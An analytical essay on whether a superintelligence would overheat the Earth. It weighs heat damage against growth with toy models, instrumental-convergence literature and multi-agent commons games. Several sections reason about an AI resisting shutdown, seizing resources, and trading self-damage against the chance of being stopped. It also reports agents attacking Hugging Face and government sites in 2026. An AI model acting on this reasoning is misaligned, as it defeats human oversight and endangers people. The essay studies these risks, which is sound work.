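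### Where a lone machine would stop

A simple model shows what the argument predicts for a machine with no rivals. Let *X* be its computing capacity, measured by the power it uses. Each unit of capacity is worth *b* to the machine. The heat does damage of *dX*²/2, where *d* measures how much the machine minds the heat. The square is there because each added unit does more harm than the one before: at capacity *X*, one more unit adds damage of about *dX*. The net value of the whole system is

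*V* = *bX* − *dX*²/2

Growth pays as long as one more unit brings more benefit than damage, that is, while *b* is greater than *dX*. The machine should therefore stop at

*X* = *b*/*d*

Suppose each terawatt is worth 1 point and *d* is 0.001. The machine then stops growing at 1,000 TW, which would warm the planet by about 0.6 K before feedbacks. This happens to be Freitas's limit for all the machinery on Earth. The value of *d* is illustrative, and the table shows only the shape of the trade-off.

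| Power use (TW) | Benefit | Heat damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 31 | 219 |
| 500 | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | −4,000 |

Doubling power from 500 to 1,000 TW still adds more benefit than damage. Doubling it again to 2,000 TW adds 1,000 points of benefit and 1,500 of damage, leaving the machine with no net gain.

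In the model, the machine grows until it reaches a stopping point it has chosen. Today's data centers use about 0.05 TW. At that level, the damage from one more unit of power is a twenty-thousandth of the benefit, so heat gives the machine almost no reason to limit its growth. It could double its power more than 14 times before reaching 1,000 TW, and during those doublings an observer could not tell it apart from a machine that intended never to stop.

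The stopping point also depends on the machine's values. If it minded heat a tenth as much, it would stop at 10,000 TW, where the Earth would be nearly 6 K warmer even without feedbacks. It would reach that point only 3.3 doublings later, which is little more than three years for a machine that doubles every year.

Real damage probably wouldn't follow such a smooth curve. Processors work about as well in a climate that is 1 K warmer, while a runaway greenhouse could destroy nearly everything. A machine that cared only about its hardware might therefore expect almost no harm from its heat until it came close to a runaway, and then more harm than it could accept. It would still stop growing, but much later than the smooth curve suggests. It would have to stop well short of a runaway, because the oceans warm slowly and temperatures would keep rising after it stopped.

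### Civilizations that might have slowed down

No one has observed a superintelligence approaching a heat limit, so the nearest thing to evidence comes from arguments about civilizations, particularly about the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that people see no sign of alien civilizations even though the galaxy is old enough for one to have spread across it many times. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilization. If so, fast-growing civilizations would collapse or switch to slower growth, and the slow ones would not have reached Earth yet.

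Their evidence comes from human societies. The !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert are intelligent but have not expanded exponentially. World population growth is slowing. They write that people on Easter Island used up their resources and their numbers fell sharply, though archaeologists and geneticists have since disputed this. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) notes that they call exponential expansion unsustainable without drawing on research in ecological economics or on records of the "Great Acceleration", the rapid growth of the world economy since the 1950s.

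These examples show that intelligent beings can live without constant expansion, but not that intelligence leads to restraint, since the !Kung San are no more intelligent than the people who built industrial economies. The absence of visible alien civilizations isn't conclusive evidence either, because the sky would look just as empty if civilizations restrained themselves, collapsed, or hardly ever arose.

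*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) objects that unsustainable growth can't explain why we see no other civilizations if it stops only some of them before they begin colonizing other stars. Heat is an especially poor explanation, because a civilization that had reached its planet's heat limit could still expand in space. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves acknowledge that the limit to growth may lie beyond a single planet, and that exponential growth might be safe until a civilization has filled its solar system.

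Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, give foresight a larger role. They start from research showing that wages, patents, crime and total energy use in cities grow faster than population. If a quantity grows as population to the power *β*, with *β* around 1.2, the growth equation leads to infinite demand in a finite time. A city avoids this by innovating, which resets the equation, but the next crisis comes sooner. The time between crises is roughly proportional to 1/*N*^(*β*−1), where *N* is the population at the start of each cycle. With *β* at 1.2, a population ten times larger has about 37 percent less time to find the next innovation.

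Wong and Bartlett propose that a world connected by computers behaves like one giant city and eventually faces crises faster than it can solve them, which they call "asymptotic burnout". They add that exchanges between artificial agents might raise the scaling exponent *β* further. A civilization can escape through a "homeostatic awakening", in which it works out where it is heading and gives up unbounded growth for stability and well-being. It must discover the danger early enough to reorganize before the collapse.

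A superintelligence could learn about the heat limit on its first day, and a singleton would not have to persuade billions of people to change how they live. But to slow down, it would also need to want stability more than growth, and the theory gives no reason why a machine would.

Wong and Bartlett offer several cases of people changing course. Bhutan's government aims at "Gross National Happiness" instead of economic output. Countries banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, cut the world's nuclear arsenal from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000, and agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. The ozone case most resembles the heat problem, because scientists identified a harmful by-product and governments acted before the worst happened. But industry could replace the banned chemicals and keep growing, so the case shows people removing a danger without giving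 up growth. Wong and Bartlett write that there is "no evidence yet that this idea is true" beyond the patterns of life on Earth it is based on.

Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, doubt that findings about cities apply to civilizations. The pattern varies even among cities. In India, crime grows more slowly than population (*β* ≈ 0.87). They also interpret the collapses that Wong and Bartlett cite, those of Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, as local reorganizations within a human civilization that kept growing, because neighboring or later societies absorbed their knowledge and resources.

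One of their supporting arguments is that societies can study earlier crises. Better research and government may let some of them manage the dangers of growth without giving it up. In that case, foresight would lead to continued growth with fewer accidents. A superintelligence that foresaw the heat limit might likewise look for a way around it.

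## Why a single system might still grow fast

A system with no rivals could wait without being overtaken, but it might still have reasons to grow quickly. Someone might switch it off before it is secure, and more computers would help it with almost anything it is trying to do.

### The argument for getting resources early

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. These include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being turned off, because it could then play no more chess, and it would try to break into other machines and copy itself. It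 would do all this even without a built-in wish to live or to own things, because space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost every goal.

A system has reason to grow fast because getting resources sooner lets it use them for longer and keep others from using them, according to Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, stresses the danger that shutdown poses to a system's goal. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a capable system with a goal would treat being switched off as an obstacle to that goal, even without anything like a human survival instinct.

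Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis of instrumental convergence its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that even a superintelligence without competitors would have reason to acquire more computers than it needed to run its own mind. More computers would let it think faster or for longer, and more matter would let it build backups and defenses. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to work out how to run that planet better and to guard it.

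Even a system with a modest goal may have an incentive to grow. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to recheck the count repeatedly, since each check makes success slightly more certain.

But he adds that this holds only if the extra resources have no relevant downside for the machine, and waste heat is one. On a warming planet, the paperclip machine should stop checking once another check would add less certainty than its heat would take away. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion also relies on resources in space becoming very easy to obtain once a system can launch probes that copy themselves, so it supports leaving the Earth much more strongly than overheating it.

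### The same argument for caution

Omohundro's robot would also try to avoid damage. He expects such systems to toughen their hardware and keep copies of their data in different places, because damage is usually local. Planetary heating would reach copies on every continent. He also expects them to use energy efficiently and to divide resources so that one more unit would do equal good in any use. Such a system would put more resources into cooling, or into avoiding heat, whenever this protected more value than extra processors would create.

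Mathematical versions of the thesis leave the same gap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a situation as its average value across many possible goals. They prove that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead to high-power situations. A switched-off machine has very little power, and so does one whose processors have failed in the heat. The theorem gives a reason to avoid both, but doesn't settle which of the two to risk.

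*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resource-seeking more directly. Its universe consists of separate regions, and the agent chooses what to do in each. Even if the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, it can take resources from there to use elsewhere. If doing so causes no permanent loss of resources, a plan that includes taking them is at least as good as one that leaves the region alone. The paper's example is building solar panels, which eventually generate at least as much energy as it took to build them.

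This model assumes that resources are "never detrimental" and that what the agent does in one region affects the others only through the resources it gains or uses. Waste heat breaks the second assumption, because a power plant in one place warms processors in another. The model also judges a plan only by how the universe ends up, so the agent gains nothing by finishing early. The model supports the claim that an agent would take resources when doing so uses up few of its own, but not that it would hurry or accept heat damage to get them.

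Instrumental convergence therefore supports both sides, and the answer depends on how large the two dangers are.

### How much damage speed is worth

Suppose a machine can grow fast, which makes it secure at once but costs it a share *L* of everything it has, including its future. Or it can avoid the damage by growing slowly, which leaves it exposed for another *T* years. In each of those years there is a chance *h* that someone stops it for good. It then survives the wait with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*, and growing fast is better if

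*L* < 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* ≈ *hT*

The approximation works when *hT* is small. *L* can be a certain loss or a gamble, so a 5 percent chance of losing everything counts as a loss of 5 percent.

| Yearly chance of being stopped | Extra years exposed | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 5% | 10 | 40% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% |
| one in a billion | 1 | one part in a billion |

If waiting a year carries a 5 percent danger, the machine should accept up to a 5 percent chance of destroying itself to avoid the wait, since that is the same risk it would face by waiting. If the yearly danger is one in a billion, it should accept almost no damage.

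The formula assumes that growing fast ends the danger immediately. But fast growth might provoke people to act, since both Bradbury and Freitas expected heat to reveal fast-growing machines. If fast growth carries its own chance *r* of being stopped, speed is worth only about *hT* − *r*. If *h* is 5 percent, the wait is one year and *r* is 3 percent, the acceptable loss drops to 2 percent. If *r* is larger than *hT*, the machine should grow slowly even if heat does it no harm.

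Timing is a bigger problem for the case for speed. People are most likely to be able to stop a system while it is small, when its heat is harmless. By the time its heat could start a runaway, it would control hundreds of times today's world energy use and be very hard to switch off. So the danger of shutdown gives it a strong reason to grow fast early, but much less reason to keep doubling once its heat threatens its own hardware.

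The danger could last. The system might fear a revolt among its own parts, and Bostrom notes that a singleton may be unsure of its own stability. The system might also let people keep a working off switch, though they could then tell it to slow down as well. Other AIs could be a much more lasting threat.

Whether a lone system slows its growth depends mainly on how likely anyone is to stop it when its heat starts to do harm. It also depends on how much longer slow growth would leave it exposed, whether fast growth would make it safe, and how much of its future it would lose to the damage.

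### Deadlines and impatience

A machine can have reason to grow fast even if nobody threatens it. Suppose it values each year's results a fraction *δ* less than those of the year before. Delaying everything by *T* years then reduces the total value of its results by a fraction of about *δT*. If *h* is its yearly chance of being shut down, the loss it should accept for speed rises to about (*h* + *δ*)*T*. A machine that discounts by 5 percent a year and is in no danger should therefore accept the same loss as one that doesn't discount but has a 5 percent yearly chance of being shut down.

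Discounting also makes later damage count for less. At one doubling a year, today's data centers would need about 18 years to reach the start of a runaway. A machine that discounted by 5 percent a year would give a loss at that date 40 percent of its full weight, while one that discounted by 30 percent a year would give the same loss less than 0.2 percent.

Bostrom points out that discounting the future doesn't by itself stop a system from expanding, because it reduces the weight of future costs as well as future benefits. With heat, the benefits come first and most of the damage comes later, so discounting favors growth. Extreme impatience, however, discourages growth. A system that discounts by more than 50 percent a year would rather use its present capacity than invest it to have twice as much next year. A system would overheat the Earth out of impatience only if it discounted steeply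 enough to ignore the damage but not so steeply that it stopped investing.

A deadline may also favor fast growth if it is neither too short nor too long. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligence to cure cancer, ideally as quickly as possible because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within weeks, it has given every living person tumors so that it can test treatments on them. A year's delay would mean about 9 million deaths, and if the cure were its only goal, the machine would not need a habitable planet afterwards.

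The dangerous case is a machine whose deadline falls after it has built an enormous industry but before the heat cripples it. A machine with a very short deadline couldn't build enough to overheat the Earth. To get from today's data centers to the start of a runaway within a year, it would have to double its power every 20 days. If the deadline were distant, the machine would still be working when the damage came. The oceans warm slowly, which widens the window between these two cases. A machine with a deadline in that window would also be reluctant to skip its last doubling, which would provide half of its final capacity.

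### Damage it could repair or leave behind

A machine that can repair the damage from overheating mainly loses time. If overheating stopped all its computers for ten years, and it then rebuilt them and ran for a billion years, it would lose about a hundred-millionth of its future. Even a one-in-a-million chance of being permanently stopped during a year's wait would then justify hurrying. Of the three reasons for speed, this one could most easily change a patient machine's decision.

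This works only if enough industry survives to do the rebuilding. Repairing the planet would also be much harder than replacing its machines. In a full runaway greenhouse, the Earth could radiate only 50 to 70 W/m² more than the sunlight it now absorbs. If the machines were off and the planet still reflected as much sunlight as it does today, it would take roughly 3,000 to 4,500 years to shed the heat that had vaporized the oceans. Blocking all sunlight would cut this to about 750 years.

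A machine that expected to last a billion years might accept such a delay, but only if it had self-sufficient industry running elsewhere before conditions on the Earth became severe. It could then also keep growing there, which would remove much of the reason for heating the Earth.

### Misjudging the limit

The published estimates of where a runaway begins span about 1.6 doublings of energy use, and a system might gamble that the true limit is near the top of that range. Suppose the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, measured in doublings, and that the system would lose everything if it stayed above the limit. A system that accepted a 5 percent risk could go 5 percent of the way through the range, or 0.08 of a doubling, which would take it from 600 to about 630 times today's energy use. Even a fairly desperate system would therefore have little reason to pass the lowest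 estimate on purpose just because the limit is uncertain.

The system could also exceed the limit by mistake if its climate model were wrong. If the true limit were half of what the system believed, its heat output would pass that limit one doubling before reaching the level it thought was safe. The system would have a year to find the error in between if its output doubled every year, but only a month if it doubled every month, and in a month the oceans would hardly have begun to warm.

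A brief mistake might not be fatal, though. Machines stop producing heat when they shut down, unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. Because the oceans warm slowly, a system that noticed its mistake in time could switch off part of its industry and let the planet cool. The mistake would destroy the system only if it was a large one and the system either failed to notice or was unwilling to cut back. A system that understood its own uncertainty could slow down for a while near the lowest estimate and take measurements.

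### Whether it would want unlimited resources

The argument for speed so far depends on a superintelligence wanting as many resources as it could get. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that defenders of this view conflate several claims. Even if power is useful for many goals, agents with those goals may not pursue it, or may not pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

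A superintelligence might find more computers very useful and still decline to build them if they would make the planet uninhabitable. Anyone who predicts that it would overheat the Earth must show that it would care far more about what the computers are for than about keeping the planet habitable. Thorstad argues that neither the usual informal arguments nor Turner's theorem shows this.

Thorstad also tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. He told it that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to infect people with tumors to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence because, as MIRI points out, an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having human values. But his distinction between finding something useful and pursuing it at any cost doesn't depend on the experiment.

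In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds a bias toward keeping those desires and a bias toward choices that leave less to chance. The second bias could lead a superintelligence to grow either fast or slowly, since it can't be sure how the climate would respond to fast growth or what people would do if it grew slowly.

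Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that random desires may be a poor guide to real systems, whose goals come from human intentions and training. The same criticism applies to arguments for convergence that consider all possible goals. They also report an objection by the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling its successor's goals. That concern could limit its growth regardless of heat.

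Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He proves that power is useful for most goals in several precise senses, but also that no such general measure can rank every set of options. Growing fast at the risk of heat damage and growing slowly at the risk of shutdown may well be options that such a measure cannot rank. If so, we would have to know the system's goals to predict its choice.

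Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, such as a system that people can still stop but soon won't be able to. That system would have strong reasons to grow quickly, but its waste heat at that stage would probably be far too small to harm it.

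## What rivals would change

A lone superintelligence bears all the damage that its heat does to machines. If it shares the planet with rivals, they bear part of the damage, while it keeps everything it gains from its own computers. Each superintelligence may then keep growing well past the point where a lone one would stop, even if they all understand the physics perfectly.

### When rivals share the damage

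The one-machine model extends easily to *N* equal agents. Let *x* be one agent's power use and *X* the total for all of them. Each unit is still worth *b* to the agent that owns it, and the total damage is still *dX*²/2, but each agent bears only 1/*N* of it. An agent's net value is therefore

*v* = *bx* − *dX*²/(2*N*)

If the agent adds one more unit, it gains *b*, and its share of the damage rises by *dX*/*N*. Growth pays until the two are equal, which happens at

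*X* = *N* × *b*/*d*

A lone machine would stop at *b*/*d*, so *N* agents together grow *N* times as far. Putting this total into the original formula for net value gives

*V* = (*b*²/2*d*) × *N*(2 − *N*)

For one agent, this is the highest value the planet can yield. For two agents it is zero, and for three or more it is a loss. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before, with each terawatt worth 1 point and *d* at 0.001.

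| Agents | Total power (TW) | Benefit | Heat damage | Net value | Net value per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | −4,000 | −1,000 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 72,000 | −60,000 | −5,000 |

Twelve rival agents would reach the power use at which a runaway may begin, though a single machine with the same values would stop 3.6 doublings earlier.

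Two agents could avoid this by agreeing to stop at 500 TW each, for a net gain of 250 points each. But if one broke the agreement and grew to 1,500 TW, it would have a net gain of 500 points and the other would have a net loss of 500.

The model fixes the total but not how the agents divide it. Once the total reaches *N* × *b*/*d*, nobody gains by adding more, so whoever builds first keeps the larger share. Rivals therefore have reason to hurry as well as to overshoot. Restraint by only some agents would not lower the total. If all but one stopped growing, the last would profit from expanding until it had brought the total to the same level by itself, unless the others prevented it.

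Other models of a shared resource predict less overuse. In the two-player game in *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (2025), each player uses a third of the resource's capacity, though both would do better if each used a quarter. Their total use is a third higher than the best level, rather than double it.

*Cooperative behavior in a spatial model of "commons"* uses a similar formula for any number of agents. Each agent earns *x*(2 − *X*/*N*), so total income peaks at *X* = *N* and falls to zero at 2*N*. If each maximizes its own income, the total *X* settles at 2*N*²/(*N* + 1). Ten agents would overshoot the peak by 82 percent but still earn a third of the maximum. In one case of *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026), the players likewise never take enough to destroy the resource.

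The results differ because overuse makes every unit less productive in the income formula, so growth stops being worthwhile before all the gains are lost. In the heat model, a processor is worth as much on a hot planet as on a cool one. The income formula fits better if heat mainly makes processors harder to cool, while the heat model fits better if heat destroys other things the agents need, such as the oceans or their chance of a long future. Overshooting is common in these models, but whether two agents lose the entire gain depends on the choice between the income formula and the heat model.

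The value of partial agreement does too. *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games* (2021) uses a shared resource to illustrate how users can benefit when only some cooperate. With the income formula, if nine of ten agents act as a single agent, total income rises from 33 to 89 percent of the maximum. But the agent that stayed out gets half of that income, so each of the ten would rather be the one that stays out.

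A runaway greenhouse is more like a cliff than a smooth curve. If everyone knew exactly where the cliff was, rivals could stop just short of it, since any agent that crossed it would lose everything. Uncertainty brings the problem back. Suppose, as before, that the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 600 and 1,800 times today's energy use, measured in doublings. If *X* is in multiples of today's use, the chance that it is safe is

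*S* = ln(1,800/*X*) / ln 3

An agent using *x* can expect to keep *x* × *S*. One more unit adds *S* to this, but it also takes away *x*/(*X* ln 3) by putting everything the agent already has at slightly more risk. For *N* equal agents, the two balance at

*X* = 1,800 × *e*^(−1/*N*)

A lone machine would stop at about 660 times today's energy use and run a 9 percent risk of disaster. Two would go to about 1,090 times with a 54 percent risk, and ten to about 1,630 times with a 91 percent risk. Rivals go further because each gets all of the power it adds but risks only its own share of what the planet holds.

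### Selection for growth

Rivals could overheat the planet even if nearly all of them were willing to hold back. For example, 100 equal systems might together use 0.05 TW, as much as today's data centers. Out of caution, 99 of them double their power use only every two years, while one doubles its use every year, and none of them ever changes its rate. After 13 years, the fast grower uses about as much power as the rest combined. In the twenty-fifth year the total reaches 12,000 TW, and the fast grower uses 98 percent of it. Without it, the others would have taken 36 years to reach that total.

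The heat doesn't correct this, because it harms the cautious systems as much as the reckless one. But for the first 13 years, the 99 cautious systems together have more power than the reckless one. If they were willing to act, they could stop it and end the selection for growth.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to space. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, only colonists who spread at the highest speed they can sustain will stay near the frontier. Hanson could therefore predict how the frontier would behave without knowing what most colonists want. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that some of our descendants might plunder their surroundings while others might disturb them as little as possible, and that which kind prevails depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a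 crucial era. Taylor makes a similar point by contrasting competing agents with a coordinated regime.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among corporations and militaries will favor AI agents that deceive, gain power and pursue their own interests. *The Selfish Machine* objects that people select AI systems with foresight and can choose docile, obedient ones. A customer who pays the electricity bill might also prefer a system that uses less power. But *The Selfish Machine* agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

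By the time AI systems could heat a whole planet, people would probably no longer be choosing which ones to copy. The objection could still apply if the AIs themselves had foresight and chose their successors carefully, but each would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

### Rivals inside a single machine

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen think that even a singleton would face selection for growth, because it would consist of many parts that wear out, change and get copied. They call their theory substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the material a system is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence* defines it as the theory that evolutionary pressure will gradually turn a self-sufficient AI toward expanding itself, until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life. If the theory is right, the only safe course would be not to build such an AI.

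*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* makes its argument in nine steps, starting from the claim that no system can foresee every effect of repairing, upgrading and copying its own machinery. Some new parts will therefore favor growth more than the system intended, and these will tend to persist and multiply. Stopping them for good would take more control than any system can have. Over time, parts that serve their own needs replace parts that serve the original goals. The expansion eventually destroys life, because machines would outcompete it and because making chips requires temperatures and chemicals that kill living things.

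In a discussion of the theory, a critic offered India's sacred cows as a counterexample, since Hindus have refused to eat them for thousands of years. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that restraint among machines would have to be nearly universal to save humanity. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* similarly argues that any barrier between machines and living things would have to be perfect for all time, because one pinhole would be enough to make it fail.

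Landry estimates that selection of this kind would take less than 500 years to destroy the world's ecosystems. Ellen supports a timescale of centuries with a calculation about waste heat. He writes that technology's energy use has grown exponentially for about a thousand years and that, if this continues, the Earth's surface will be hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years.

By the simple formula for direct heat, that would require growth of about 3 percent a year, faster than the 2 percent of recent decades. At 2 percent it would take about 580 years, although a runaway would melt lead sooner. More importantly, such a trend may not last, as von Hoerner's forecast showed. The extrapolation also doesn't show that selection is driving the growth.

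Supporters and critics mostly agree that the theory depends on its claim about control. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* doesn't try to prove this claim and argues only that the theory is plausible. In the discussion below the essay, one critic replied that small errors don't have to build up, since engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. A superintelligence could put more resources into backups and monitoring than they do. Another thought the process would matter on a relevant timescale only if the superintelligence were incompetent.

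Selection needs variation, and error correction can remove most of it. Suppose a machine has six independent checks, each of which misses one harmful change in a thousand. Together they would miss only one in a billion billion, so even if a quadrillion harmful changes occurred, the checks would probably catch them all.

Ellen accepts that this works for copying bits but doubts that it works for a system that keeps learning, where a perfectly copied program may behave differently in new surroundings. The checks also might not be independent, because a harmful change that passes one may pass them all. A defender of the theory cited the Boeing jet that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. That is a fair example of an unforeseen failure, but regulators then grounded similar jets for inspection, so it doesn't show that failures must accumulate.

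Heat is an especially good case for the critics, because a singleton could keep its parts from overheating the planet without understanding everything they were doing. It could measure how much power they used and cut off any that took too much. A rogue group that started with one gigawatt would need more than 23 doublings to reach 12,000 TW, so the singleton would have many chances to notice it.

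Landry and Ellen would probably answer that selection would also gradually remove the meters and switches. Ellen expects evolution to remove safeguards that people impose because these make the machines less able to reproduce. A limit on heat is different because it also protects the machines.

Even so, selection might not preserve the limit on growth. Animals evolved defenses against cancer because those without them left fewer offspring. A planet-wide machine would have no competing planets, so selection could not favor the one with the best defenses. The machine would have to design its own defenses in advance, well enough to last.

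### Whether rivals could agree

Rivals would gain a lot from a binding agreement. In the heat model, an agreement would take each agent from 0 to 250 points if there were two agents, and from a loss of 1,000 points to a gain of 125 if there were four. Each agent would gain more from an agreement as the number of rivals grew, though an agreement may also become harder to reach.

Rival AIs could also merge. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must bargain, enforce contracts and cope with incomplete knowledge of each other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get people inside the larger company to serve its aims. Dai suggested that two AIs might find merging much more attractive, because they could create a third AI with their combined goals. That AI would own all the machines and bear all the damage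 from their heat, so it would stop growing at the same point as a single AI without rivals.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* develops this idea and predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily than people do, and on a larger scale. They might build the joint system at a site that all of them monitor, then hand over their resources to it in stages. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* gives two reasons for doubt. An AI may have no explicit list of goals to combine with another's, and reading another AI's code to see whether it is trustworthy may be like trying to judge a person from an MRI scan.

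Rivals could check compliance with an agreement about heat without knowing what the others were thinking, by watching their power plants and measuring their infrared glow from orbit. An agent that added 100 TW would have to hide five times humanity's current energy use. So the forum commenter who expected better commitments to bring peace before anyone could boil the oceans may be right about heat, even if AIs agree on little else.

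The other agents must be able to stop a violation as well as detect it. Suppose four equal agents have stopped growing, and one of them starts doubling every month. Within seven weeks, it has more power than the other three combined. The agreement would need enforcement that works within days, such as joint control of the switches on every large power plant.

The parties would also have to divide the heat budget. A large agent would want shares in proportion to present size, and a small one would want equal shares. If they expected present size to count, all of them would race to grow before the talks. Equal shares would give them a reason to split into several agents and claim a share for each. New rivals might also appear after the agreement was signed.

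Rivals might fear each other too much to keep an agreement to limit heat, even if everyone could measure and enforce compliance. Unlike people, a rival may grow as fast as the agent it threatens, so that agent may still have reason to grow quickly when the heat becomes severe. An agent might also accept heavy damage if it expected to win permanent control of the planet.

### What the AI companies did in 2026

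The companies building advanced AI offer some evidence of how rivals handle a shared danger, though the danger they face is unsafe AI rather than heat. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model, an agent behaves this way when it bears only part of the damage and believes that others will keep going.

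Later that year, companies paused anyway. In July, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI halted training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026).

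These pauses show that a company in a close race will sometimes give up weeks of progress without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect to bear much of the damage itself, through lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. All the rivals would share the damage from planetary heat, so each would have less reason to stop alone.

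Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Neither promise limits how fast the companies develop AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). The companies found it easier to agree on outside evaluators than on a slower pace, and one large company that stays out can make the others reluctant to slow down.

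Superintelligences might do better than companies. Competition law and their own shareholders may stop companies from merging, and companies disagree about how dangerous their products are. AIs approaching a heat limit could calculate and measure the danger. AIs that began as copies of one system might also share the same goals, in which case they would hardly be rivals.

Superintelligences might also do worse than companies. Governments can fine a company, inspect it or order it to stop, and its executives have to live on the same planet as everyone else. Superintelligences might have no authority above them, and a rival that doubles its power every month would leave them far less time to negotiate than the companies have had.

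## Ways to grow without heating the Earth

A superintelligence that anticipated the heat limit might be able to keep growing without making the planet hotter. It could get more computing from each joule, run on sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, shade the planet, or move its machines into space. If data centers ran only on fuel, their power use could double about 18 times from today's level before a runaway greenhouse might begin. The table gives a rough upper limit on how many doublings each route adds. For efficiency, an extra doubling means twice the computing for the same power.

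| Route | Extra doublings | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips of the present kind | about 8 | Wires and transistors waste energy |
| Chips at the Landauer limit | about 22, including those 8 | Erasing information produces heat |
| Solar panels on Earth in place of fuel | 2 to 4 | The usable sunlight runs out |
| Blocking sunlight | 3.5 | No sunlight is left to block |
| A Dyson swarm | about 35 | The Sun's whole output is in use |

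### More computing from each joule

The Landauer limit follows from the rule that total entropy cannot fall. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces it into one of them, whatever it held before. This lowers the bit's entropy by *k* ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by *Q*/T. Therefore

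*Q* ≥ *k*T ln 2

At 300 K this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how many bit erasures an arithmetic operation requires. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one erases 8 bits, and the steps in between erase a few more, so the essay assumes ten erasures per operation. At the minimum heat per erasure, that allows about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. NVIDIA advertises 7 × 10²⁰ such operations a second for a 100-megawatt site built with its Vera Rubin chips, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. The site would therefore give off about five million times the minimum heat, a gap of 22 doublings. This gap is wider than the factor of 100,000 for a single logic gate because each operation uses many gates and has to move data around.

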